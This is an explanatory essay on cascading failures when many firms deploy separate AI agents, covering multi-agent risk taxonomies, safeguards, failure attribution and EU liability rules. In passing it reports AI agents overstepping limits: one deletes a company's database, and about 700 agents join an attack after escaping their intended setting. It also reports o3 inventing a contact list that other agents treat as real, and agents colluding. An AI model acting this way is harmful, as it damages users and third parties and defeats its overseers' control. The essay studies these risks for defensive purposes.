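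Critch and Krueger describe a harder case. One group runs a powerful AI system that lacks one crucial ability. A second group publishes an algorithm, the system learns about it, and the combination becomes too powerful for anyone to stop. No single team developed the dangerous system, and no one coordinated the work to make it safe. Either group might have prevented the result by acting differently, so each could blame the other.

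Krueger also objected that Clarke and Whittlestone had been too ready to describe the 2018 Uber crash as an accident. He found it hard to imagine that the engineers who switched off the emergency braking did not realise this would probably make the car less safe. Clarke replied that they had not meant to call the crash simply an accident, since bad incentives had contributed too. By then Clarke found the categories more confusing than useful. In the same comment, Clarke wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of all three. One could label each case by the cause mostly responsible, but it is unclear what "mostly" means.

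The flash crash of 2010 may have involved all three. A fund company set no price limit on its sale, Navinder Sarao placed false orders, and many trading firms had good reason to protect themselves by withdrawing when the market needed buyers. Nobody can assign each cause a percentage of the crash. If a price limit would have prevented it, and so would the absence of false orders, then each cause accounts for the whole crash, and the shares would add up to more than 100%.

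## Is a cascade a category of its own?

"Accident" and "structural failure" both leave out that the jam maker, the pickle firm and the sauce maker were strangers. Each firm chose its own AI agent, and none could see or change the others'. Some researchers think this matters enough to study such settings separately. Critch and Krueger call these settings multi/multi, meaning that they involve several principals and several AI systems.

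### From one owner to many

The case for a separate category starts from Critch and Krueger's *multiplicity thesis*. When they wrote in 2020, most technical research on catastrophic risks from AI concerned one person or organisation relying on one system. They predicted that this arrangement would not last, because soon after somebody learns to delegate effectively to a powerful AI system, other people will have reasons to want a share of it or a system like it.

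They describe four ways this could happen. Two of them add principals. Outsiders may want to own or help control the system because it can do so much, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The other two add systems. The creators can make money by selling copies, and rival research groups may copy what the system can do.

Suppose a software company builds a purchasing agent for the jam maker alone and tests it thoroughly. A year later it sells a copy to the pickle firm, and a competitor builds a similar agent for the sauce maker. Nobody has tested what happens when all three buy jars in the same week. For this reason, Critch and Krueger distinguish the benefits of research from those of deployment. Research on single systems helps people understand groups of systems, but releasing the resulting products too early can do harm, because their designers did not allow for how they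 would interact.

It is less clear that this calls for new technical work. On the optimistic view that Critch and Krueger describe, people who had good individual AI systems could coordinate their use by non-technical means, as countries did with the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It banned the chemicals called CFCs 14 years after scientists discovered that they damage the ozone layer. The community that manages the internet's basic protocols also has no formal hierarchy but agrees on common standards.

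On the pessimistic view, people would struggle to coordinate unless researchers had already prepared technical solutions. Critch and Krueger's main example is the flash crash of 2010, which they attribute to competing parties using trading algorithms. They also cite the First World War, when military tactics lagged behind weapons such as the machine gun. In a thought experiment, they imagine that in ten years half of all people can think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up, but so might pollution and violent attempts to seize power.

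Critch and Krueger make a value judgement that it is wise to work out the technical details before the world needs them, without predicting which view will prove right.

The flash crash gives the pessimistic view only partial support. The firms' programs did interact in a way that no firm wanted, but the exchanges could already pause trading and cancel trades, so the competing firms had accepted some common rules in advance. The treaty on CFCs is a poor model for a cascade. It took fourteen years, which may be quick for diplomacy but is too slow for an event like the flash crash, most of which was over in half an hour. The internet's standards are a closer parallel, because computers need common rules before they can exchange data.

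Critch's worry extends beyond markets to existential risk. He thinks the most likely source of that risk is externalities from many competing AI systems and stakeholders, according to the introduction to the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. An *externality* is a harm that falls on outsiders, like the jar shortage that the jam maker caused for its neighbours. Companies have commercial reasons to fix problems that annoy their customers, but often weaker reasons to protect everybody else.

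### What tests of single systems miss

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. They add that errors that are acceptable in one system can compound in a network, and that agents can come into conflict even when each serves its own principal well. Their report therefore excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system.

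In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on different driving rules. One learned to move right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other learned to move left, as in India. A third model described road scenes to both. The two trained drivers failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in only 2 of 40. Each trained driver would probably have done well among drivers from its own country.

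The result shows that two competent systems can fail together, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory, because the researchers chose rules that were bound to clash. The failure was also a faultless interaction rather than a cascade.

Tests of single systems can reveal parts of a cascade. Without involving any other firm, a tester could discover that the jam maker's agent confuses cases with pallets. A tester who simulated a three-week delivery delay would see the pickle firm's agent buy half a year's supply. These tests would not show how likely the market is to produce such a delay, or how the pickle firm's purchase would affect the next buyer.

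Hammond and colleagues do not treat the spread of errors as a type of failure in its own right. They define three failure modes by the agents' goals and by what people want from them:

- In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate.
- In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

The paper then lists seven risk factors that can lead to such failures. One of them, network effects, covers the spread of errors, changes in who is connected to whom, and correlated failures of similar systems. The paper puts the flash crash under network effects and destabilising dynamics, which include feedback loops, but under none of the three failure modes. This makes sense, because the failure modes depend on what agents are trying to achieve, and an agent can confuse cases with pallets whatever its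 goal.

The risks they describe also do not require more than one principal. They expect agents to share a goal most often when a single principal deploys all of them. Their report therefore supports a category for many systems more strongly than one for many principals. A multi/multi category needs a further argument that it matters who owns the systems.

### Whether separate delegations add up to one

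The weakest part of the case is its account of what the principals delegated. On a narrow reading of "multi/multi delegation", the principals must act together, as five food makers would if they formed a buying cooperative with one agent for glass, one for lids and one for transport. A broad reading also includes five firms that run five separate agents, even if the firms have never spoken to each other.

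Critch and Krueger mostly use the term "multi/multi delegation" broadly. One of their routes to it is selling copies of a system to separate buyers. In their chapter on the subject, they discuss two self-driving cars that meet on a road, and they count the cars and their passengers as at least four agents. The passengers have no agreement with each other. Each car has to protect its own passenger well enough to keep them as a customer, while also respecting the other car.

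The narrow reading would exclude both strangers and, oddly, firms that cooperate well. Critch and Krueger count a sufficiently united institution as one stakeholder, so a cooperative that runs smoothly would be a single principal with three agents. The food makers would be several principals only while they disagreed. The narrow reading would therefore cover only groups that delegate together while still disagreeing.

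The broad reading also has a problem. To delegate is to give someone responsibility for a task, and nobody gave any agent the task of keeping the jar market stable. No firm can instruct all five agents, only its own. When the market breaks down, the jam maker's delegation has failed, and perhaps the pickle firm's has too, but there was no joint delegation that could fail.

In *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale harms from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) use "multi/multi delegation" to mean many systems serving many stakeholders at once, which people still have to achieve. They warn that separate systems can undo each other's efforts by pursuing their own aims, so they want a formal theory of how such delegation could work. In this sense, the jar market is an example of what happens without multi/multi delegation.

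One reply is that people can share a responsibility that nobody assigned. Drivers, for example, owe one another care without having signed anything. Critch and Krueger propose research on AI systems that learn to respect this kind of implicit social contract. They write that, at the scale of a whole road network, each self-driving car implicitly serves many people and institutions, who all want to avoid traffic jams. But drivers have traffic law and long-established customs, while purchasing agents may have no comparable customs to learn.

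It is clearer to describe the jar market as a multi/multi interaction made up of single/single delegations. Critch and Krueger come close to this description when they write that separate releases to different stakeholders produce a multi/multi "interaction scenario". The phrase conveys that nobody was in charge of the whole, without implying that the firms had agreed on a common task.

Counting the systems is similarly difficult. Critch and Krueger call AI systems *operationally separated* if each exchanges a lot of information internally but relatively little with the others. If the jam maker's agent consisted of ten programs that shared all their data, it would be one system. It learns about the pickle firm's agent only through prices and delivery times, so the two agents are separate. This is a rough guide with no exact threshold. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart in the tests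 that led to the Hugging Face breach, but the case for counting them as one system grew stronger as they exchanged more messages.

Critch and Krueger advise against simply treating a group of separate systems as one large agent, even when they all serve one person. That would hide the problems of how much independence each unit should have and how to divide the work. In the jar market, it would also hide that the large agent had no owner.

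### A label that changes as the failure spreads

A category is a poor guide to what went wrong if it depends on luck, as multi/multi does here. At nine in the morning, the jam maker's agent has placed a bad order, and one delegation to one system has failed. By noon the pickle firm's agent has reacted, and the failure has become multi/multi, although the original mistake has not changed. If a wholesaler had happened to have 400 spare pallets, the failure would have stayed with the jam maker.

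The best reply is to apply the label "multi/multi" to the market rather than the event. The five firms were already buying from the same wholesalers the day before the failure, so the setting was already multi/multi. Similarly, a doctor can call a crowded hospital ward high-risk for infection while everyone in it is still well.

This reply answers the objection, but it gives up the idea that a cascade is a separate kind of failure, because the market is also multi/multi in quiet weeks, during common-cause failures, and during interactions that involve no fault.

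### Counting parties and naming causes

A related objection is that the number of parties does not explain anything. A motorway pile-up involves many drivers, but the cause may be ice. During the AWS outage, the company's own software kept sending requests that slowed the recovery. A year later, other organisations' mail servers slowed Microsoft's recovery in much the same way. The formula for the branching ratio, R, does not include the number of parties.

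A cascade also doesn't have to involve emergent behaviour, which Darius and colleagues define as behaviour of a system that nobody can deduce or explain from its individual components. The jar shortage fits this definition poorly, because anyone who knows the delivery times can easily explain each agent's behaviour.

But the number of owners could affect R indirectly. The laboratory experiments suggest that agents with different principals check one another less than members of a designed team do. Suppose each agent has eight contacts, and an unchecked fault has a 20% chance of passing to each of them. If checks inside a firm catch half of these faults and there are no checks between firms, R is 0.8 inside the firm and 1.6 between firms. A cascade would soon die out inside the firm but might keep spreading between firms.

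The effect could also go the other way, because an agent may deal with fewer agents outside its own firm. With only four outside contacts, R between firms would again be 0.8. The claim that separate ownership makes faults spread more easily is therefore plausible but unproven. Researchers could test it by planting the same fault in two groups of agents that differ only in whether they have one owner or several.

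Another reply does not depend on causes. For Critch and Russell, a classification is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful action. They point out that sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every harm but teach nobody anything. "Workplace injury" covers both burns and falls, so it does not name a cause, but it draws attention to the employer. By this standard, a category for many principals and many systems is worth having if it draws attention to people or measures that "accident" and "structural failure" miss. Two other ways of sorting are meant to do this more directly.

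### Sorting by who is accountable

Critch and Russell classify harms to whole societies with a series of yes-or-no questions. They begin by asking whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the AI technology. If there is no such group, the harm belongs to a type they call *diffusion of responsibility*. If there is one, they ask what it expected and intended, which leads to five more types:

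- *Bigger than expected*, where the creators expected no major effect on society
- *Worse than expected*, where they expected a large effect but not a harmful one
- *Willful indifference*, where they foresaw the harm as a side effect and went ahead
- *Criminal weaponization*, where creators who do not act for a state intended the harm
- *State weaponization*, where a state intended it

They use the flash crash as an example of diffuse responsibility, because programs from many companies took part. They also tell a fictional story about a free program that predicts whether someone will be arrested. Employers turn away applicants with high scores, and some of those who cannot find work start to steal. The police use the program too, so they investigate more unemployed people and make more arrests, which raises the scores further. The harm builds up from the combined actions of users who never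 coordinated, so a search for one careless or malicious creator would miss it.

This scheme can put the same cascade in different categories, however. If the five food makers rent their agents from five suppliers, responsibility is diffuse. If they all rent from one, there is a unified creator, and the failure counts as bigger or worse than expected. Critch and Russell discuss a similar case, in which a bot suggests a lunchtime walk in New York's Central Park. One person who follows the advice has a pleasant break, but a million people who receive it at once find the park terribly crowded. They classify this as "bigger than expected", although the trouble comes from many copies acting at the same time.

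People may also disagree about who is accountable, as the FAA and its contractor did about the ground stop. Anyone who thinks the fund company's missing price limit caused the flash crash could name that firm as the one accountable. People have to settle such disputes before they can classify the event, so the classification does not help settle them.

### Sorting by the rules that the parties share

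Reid and colleagues define three tiers by the minimum of common rules that everyone involved can rely on. The tiers run from singular governance, where one organisation runs every agent, through federated governance to open environments, which have no central authority. A firm can identify its tier before anything goes wrong, without deciding who would be to blame. Reid and colleagues intend this use because the available controls, and the people who can use them, change from one tier to the next. New kinds of failure also appear, such as those caused by owners' conflicting incentives in federated settings.

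Even in the same market, a classification can change under one scheme and stay the same under the other. If the jar wholesalers set up a common ordering platform with a limit on each order, the food makers move from an open environment to federated governance, but it is no clearer who is accountable for a shortage. If the food makers all switch to the same software supplier, there is now a unified creator, but they share no more rules than before.

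The tiers do not show how a failure spread, because a cascade, a common-cause failure and a faultless interaction can each happen in any tier. Agents can also leave the tier their owner planned for, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face breach.

### Where the reported cases fall

The table counts the principals and systems that helped to cause or spread each failure, but not customers who only lost a service. The last column distinguishes mere dependence from reactions that left other systems worse off.

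| Case | Principals | Systems | First fault | Reaction or dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Many | Many | Disputed | Reaction |
| Amazon booksellers, 2011 | Two | Two | None clear | Reaction |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | One | One program on eight servers | Yes | No harmful reaction reported |
| Citigroup, 2022 | One, then probably others | Several | Yes | Probably reaction, through prices |
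| AWS, 2025 | One | Several | Yes | Reaction inside AWS, dependence outside |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Cloudflare and some customers | Many | Yes | Both |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Microsoft and owners of mail servers | Many | Yes | Both |
| FAA ground stop, 2026 | One or two | Several network devices | Disputed | Reaction in the network, dependence outside |
| PocketOS, 2026 | One | One | Yes | Dependence |
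| Anthropic's package, 2026 | Anthropic and the owners of 15 systems | 16 | Yes | Reaction |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | One | About 700 agents | None traced to one agent | Reaction |
| Grok and Bankrbot, 2026 | Two, perhaps more | Two | No, a user's trick | Reaction |
| Invented package name, 2025–26 | Several | Perhaps a dozen | Yes | Neither; a shared faulty file |

Classifying cases by the number of principals and systems involved puts the AWS and Microsoft cases in different categories, although repeated requests slowed the recovery in both. It also groups the booksellers' case, in which the programs worked as instructed, with the case of Anthropic's package, which began with a misconfigured test.

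Sorting by accountability separates the flash crash from the losses at Knight and Citigroup, where regulators held a single firm responsible in each case. Most of these cases are smaller than the harms Critch and Russell had in mind, so placing them takes some guesswork. PocketOS and the Hugging Face breach both seem to fit "bigger than expected", a category whose examples include a lab leak. The scheme would then put one agent that deleted a database in the same category as 700 agents that joined an attack.

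If one extends the three tiers to older trading programs, the flash crash, Knight and Citigroup all fall under federated governance, because exchange rules applied to everyone involved. The tiers separate these cases from Grok and Bankrbot, whose owners had no reported agreement about how the two agents should interact. PocketOS falls outside the scheme, because Reid and colleagues cover only failures between two or more agents. The Hugging Face breach fits two tiers, since it began under singular governance and ended in an open environment.

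None of these schemes distinguishes reaction from dependence, so none picks out cascades. A category for cascades would have to combine the setting with the way the failure spread, covering only faults in one principal's delegation that spread by reaction through systems belonging to others. The cases of Citigroup, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Anthropic's package come closest, but the published accounts do not follow the failure beyond a second owner's systems. The reactions went on longer in the flash crash and the booksellers' price loop, but neither case has an undisputed first fault.

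## What stops a cascade, and who can act

A safeguard against another jar shortage can make a bad order less likely, make other agents less likely to pass the problem on, or limit the damage once several agents have failed.

The branching process described earlier helps to compare the first two measures. If R is below 1, each first fault leads to 1/(1 − R) failures on average, counting itself. Ten first faults a year therefore cause 50 failures if R is 0.8. Halving the number of first faults leaves 25 failures, but halving R leaves about 17. If R is 0.2, the same ten faults cause 12.5 failures. Halving the faults then leaves about six, while halving R leaves 11. The two measures are equally good when R is two-thirds. Careful testing is the better investment when R is lower than that, and checks between systems are better when it is higher. R appears to be unmeasured for independently deployed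 agents, so firms have to guess which applies to them.

### Tests and limits on a single system

The owner of an agent can test it without asking anyone. A test with orders in jars, cases and pallets might have revealed the jam maker's problem in an afternoon. Rare faults are harder to find. An agent that makes a serious error on 1% of orders still has about a 5% chance of handling 300 varied test orders without one. If it then handled 1,000 orders a month, it would make about ten serious errors in that time.

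A fixed limit works even if nobody foresaw the error. A cap of 20 pallets a week stops an order for 400, as long as the cap is in separate software that the agent cannot change. The best evidence comes from trading. In 2022, fixed limits blocked more than half of a mistaken Citigroup order, but gaps in the limits let much of the rest through.

Reid and colleagues suggest limits on how fast an agent acts, how much it consumes in total and how often it uses its tools, though they acknowledge the right levels are hard to choose. They also want agents to recheck their authority before each important action. In one example, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

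People can approve large orders themselves, but they tire when agents send too many requests. An organisation can measure the effect by mixing known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Staged releases

A software company that supplies 200 firms can send an update to two of them first and wait before sending it to the rest. If the update drops decimal commas, two firms place bad orders instead of 200. Staggering updates limits the size of a common-cause failure, and the supplier can do it alone.

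But a small first stage may not reveal the fault. Suppose a faulty update causes an average of one visible error per 1,000 days of use. If two firms use it for five days, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them sees an error. With a hundred firms, the chance rises to 39%, but by then half the customers have the faulty update.

Cloudflare sent its faulty file to its whole network in 2025, and a staged release might have contained the damage. Microsoft released its faulty 2026 update over several weeks, but this did not help because the defect did visible harm only under heavy load. Such outages cannot show how often staged releases succeed, because a company that withdraws an update after the first stage rarely makes the news.

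Reid and colleagues recommend a similar approach for groups of agents. A firm would start with a few agents in an isolated environment. Before adding more, it would corrupt some of their messages on purpose and see whether the group stops the error from spreading. A firm can do this with its own agents, but to test with other firms' agents it needs those firms' cooperation or stand-ins for their agents. The results with stand-ins depend on how well the firm has guessed what the real agents would do.

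### Checks where work changes hands

Fixed formats reduce the chance that one agent misunderstands another. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in prose. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books business class from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had used a form with fields for the departure airport and cabin class, the booking agent would have seen that they were empty and asked for the missing details.

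A form catches missing information more easily than wrong information. The jam maker's order for 400 pallets was complete, so it would have passed. Firms can also define the same field differently. One may use "deadline" for the day goods leave the warehouse, and another for the day they arrive. A single organisation can set the format for its own agents, but separate firms have to agree on both the form and the definitions.

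Checks on content can catch some of the remaining errors. Adding an inspector and telling agents to challenge each other worked well for one of the teams Huang and colleagues tested, though that team had a single operator. Xing and Lin propose that a planning agent accept a model's output only if the model's uncertainty is low enough, and otherwise ask a person or use a fallback. They do not report testing this, and it would miss errors a model makes with confidence.

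Using models from different companies may not stop a cascade either. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a group chat. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although people kept telling them there was no list. A label on the file showing who had created it, and from what source, might have ended the search sooner.

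Such labels could also help with repairs. If every piece of data carried a record of its origin, the businesses that had copied the wrong ferry time could find and correct their copies once the tour operator corrected its own page. The record would have to stay with the data as it passed from one firm to the next, so the firms would need a common system.

Not every firm has to install a check for it to stop a cascade. Suppose R is 1.6 without checks, and a check stops 80% of the faults that reach an agent. If a share p of the agents have the check and are spread evenly among the others, then

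R = 1.6 × (1 − 0.8p).

R falls below 1 once about 47% of the agents have the check. Firms that haven't installed it then benefit anyway, so they have less reason to install it.

### Spare capacity and repeated requests

A wholesaler with plenty of jars, or a cloud company with idle servers, can absorb a fault that would otherwise spread. The owner of the stock or servers decides how much to keep and pays for it. Xing and Lin point out that backup computing also uses energy and needs cooling and maintenance, so they suggest keeping more of it when the risk is high and less when it is low. This works only if the operator can tell when the risk is high. Microsoft's gateway ran with its defect for more than three months before the outage, and an operator might have concluded from those quiet months that less spare capacity was needed.

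Limiting repeated requests takes fewer resources. If an agent tries a failing request four times, the program it uses makes four attempts for each of those, and a gateway makes four for each of the program's, one request can become 64. A *retry budget* prevents this by capping retries at a small share of normal traffic. In the earlier ten-server example, the nine servers left after the first crash ran at 94% of capacity. A 5% budget would raise that to 99%, but a 10% budget would raise it to 104% and let the cascade continue. It also helps if agents wait longer after each failure and partly randomize the wait, so that they don't all retry at once.

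The agent's owner has to set this budget, and may prefer not to if a persistent agent gets served sooner. The provider can protect itself by refusing excess requests, whoever sends them. AWS and Microsoft limited traffic while they recovered from their outages, but their engineers were making other repairs at the same time, so it is unclear how much the limits helped.

### Trading halts

A trading halt stops all the programs in a market at once, whoever owns them, and gives people time to find out why prices are moving. Only an exchange or a regulator can impose one. In the 2010 flash crash, E-mini futures stopped falling after a five-second pause, although buyers might have returned without it.

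Under current American rules, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. However, the exchanges were partly judging their own rules, and nobody can know how the market would have behaved that month without the halts.

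The prospect of a trading halt can also make matters worse. When prices are close to the level that stops trading, an investor who planned to sell at three o'clock may sell at noon for fear of being locked in. Those early sales push prices closer to that level. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. In the mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), a halt rule increases volatility and makes prices more likely to reach that level.

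On 4 January 2016, China introduced a market-wide rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices reached the first threshold that afternoon and the second within minutes of reopening. They reached both again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after it had opened, and the authorities then suspended the rule. The two thresholds were so close together that investors had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. But they were also worried about the economy, so the episode does not show how much of the selling the rule caused.

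In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied five-minute price changes on a Taiwanese exchange that did not let a share move more than 7% in a day. They found that prices sped up as they rose towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that prices sped up as they fell towards the lower one.

For AI agents that draw on a shared resource, Reid and colleagues suggest graded measures that slow the agents before pausing them. They would keep the trigger levels secret so that agents cannot exploit them. Secrecy might also weaken the magnet effect, because an agent cannot rush to act before a threshold is reached if it does not know the threshold. It might still work out the level from past halts. The jar market has no operator that could call a halt, unless the wholesalers set up a common platform.

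### What a single firm can do

The division of responsibility in the table comes from Reid and colleagues.

| Who can act | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|
| One organisation, for its own agents | Tests, narrow permissions, fixed formats, the power to stop an agent |
| Several organisations, by agreement | Shared definitions, joint tests, incident reports, rules for disputes |
| The operator of a shared platform | Compulsory formats, identity checks, common logs, cooling-off periods, pauses |
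| Volunteers on the open internet | Common standards, signed software tools, public registers of agents |

On the open internet, a firm can still restrict its own agent and treat everything the agent receives as untrusted, but it cannot make strangers do the same with theirs. The report describes many possible controls but mostly does not measure how well they work.

Voluntary restraint is unreliable when firms compete. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a resource such as a fishery or a pasture. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have used it sustainably. A food maker whose agent buys fewer jars during a shortage may just leave more for its rivals. A platform can avoid this problem by setting the same quota for everyone.

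### Finding the first fault afterwards

After a cascade, the firms need to know where it began so they can prevent another and settle who pays. Finding the origin is difficult even with a complete record of a single team.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 teams of AI agents. A program had assembled most of the teams, and engineers had designed one by hand. For each failure, three experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. The work took them about 84 hours, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers.

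The researchers then tested three ways of using a language model to find the same agent and step. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, while random guesses would have averaged about 21%. The best method for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time, while random guesses would have averaged about 12%.

Later methods do better. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a model traces which steps used the results of earlier ones, then selects up to four suspect steps and judges whether correcting each would have prevented the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the question directly to newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. For the results in the table, the models had the record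 of the failure but not the correct answer to the task. The figures for Liao and colleagues are for their own method, although an earlier method scored slightly higher, at 68.8%, on naming the agent in automatic teams. For the other two studies, each figure is the best in its column.

| Study | Agent, hand-designed team | Step, hand-designed team | Agent, automatic teams | Step, automatic teams |
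|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 53.4% | 8.8% | 51.1% | 16.6% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 82.1% | 39.3% | 66.7% | 52.4% |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others. Its percentages are consistent with a test on only 28 failures of the hand-designed team and 63 of the automatic teams, about half of the full set. Even at these rates, the models miss the decisive step in at least roughly half of the failures.

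Investigators of a cascade between firms would have less evidence, because no single firm would have all the agents' inputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared complete records with records of only what each agent had produced. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the main method's accuracy fell from 30% to 17% in identifying the step where the failure began, and from 66% to 54% in identifying the agent responsible. Running the system again from a suspected step raised accuracy in identifying the step to 33%.

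The studies also differ on what counts as the fault. Suppose the wholesaler has an agent meant to query unusual orders, and it lets the order for 400 pallets through. Zhang and colleagues would blame the jam maker's agent, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have prevented the shortage. Chen and colleagues would blame the wholesaler's agent, because the mistake was still recoverable until the check failed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several reasonable explanations, and that asking a language model the same question several times captures them well. On this view, some of the low scores arise because only one answer is counted as correct.

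Uncertain verdicts about individual failures can still show a pattern when taken together. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-designed team. A regulator with records of many cascades might likewise learn which kinds of agent tend to start them, without being sure about any single case.

Better records would help too. Reid and colleagues propose a common identity system that ties each action to a known firm, and joint logs in which each firm signs the entries for its own agents. A signature commits the firm to its account but does not prove it true.

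### Who pays when harm crosses several systems

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with part of this problem by making manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date.

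Suppose a faulty energy-saving agent from one company sends a wrong signal to another company's heating controller. The controller shuts down during a frost, a pipe bursts, and the water ruins a family's furniture. If both products were defective and both companies are liable for the damage, Article 12 lets the family hold them jointly and severally liable, which means it can claim the full amount from either company. The two companies can then divide the cost between themselves under national law. Article 13 prevents a manufacturer from reducing its liability to the family on the grounds that a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage. A court may reduce the compensation if the family was partly at fault.

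The family therefore does not have to prove which product failed first, but it still has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family has shown that the defect or link is likely.

These rules are harder to apply to a faultless interaction, because a manufacturer is not liable if its product has no defect. But courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people may connect to a product when they judge whether it is defective. If strange signals are common, a controller that shuts down whenever it receives one might be defective even though it works as designed.

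The directive would not help the food makers. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Purely economic loss, such as lost sales or higher prices, does not by itself give anyone a claim, so the rental firms that lost business when an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database would have no claim under it either. The directive is aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so it does not normally make a firm liable for giving a sound agent a bad instruction.

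Those losses fall under contracts and national law. The pickle firm has no contract with the jam maker, so it would probably have to show negligence. Courts in England and Germany seldom award compensation for negligence that caused only financial loss, though French courts do so more readily. If the food makers bought their jars through a shared platform, its terms could specify who pays when one member's agent harms another member.
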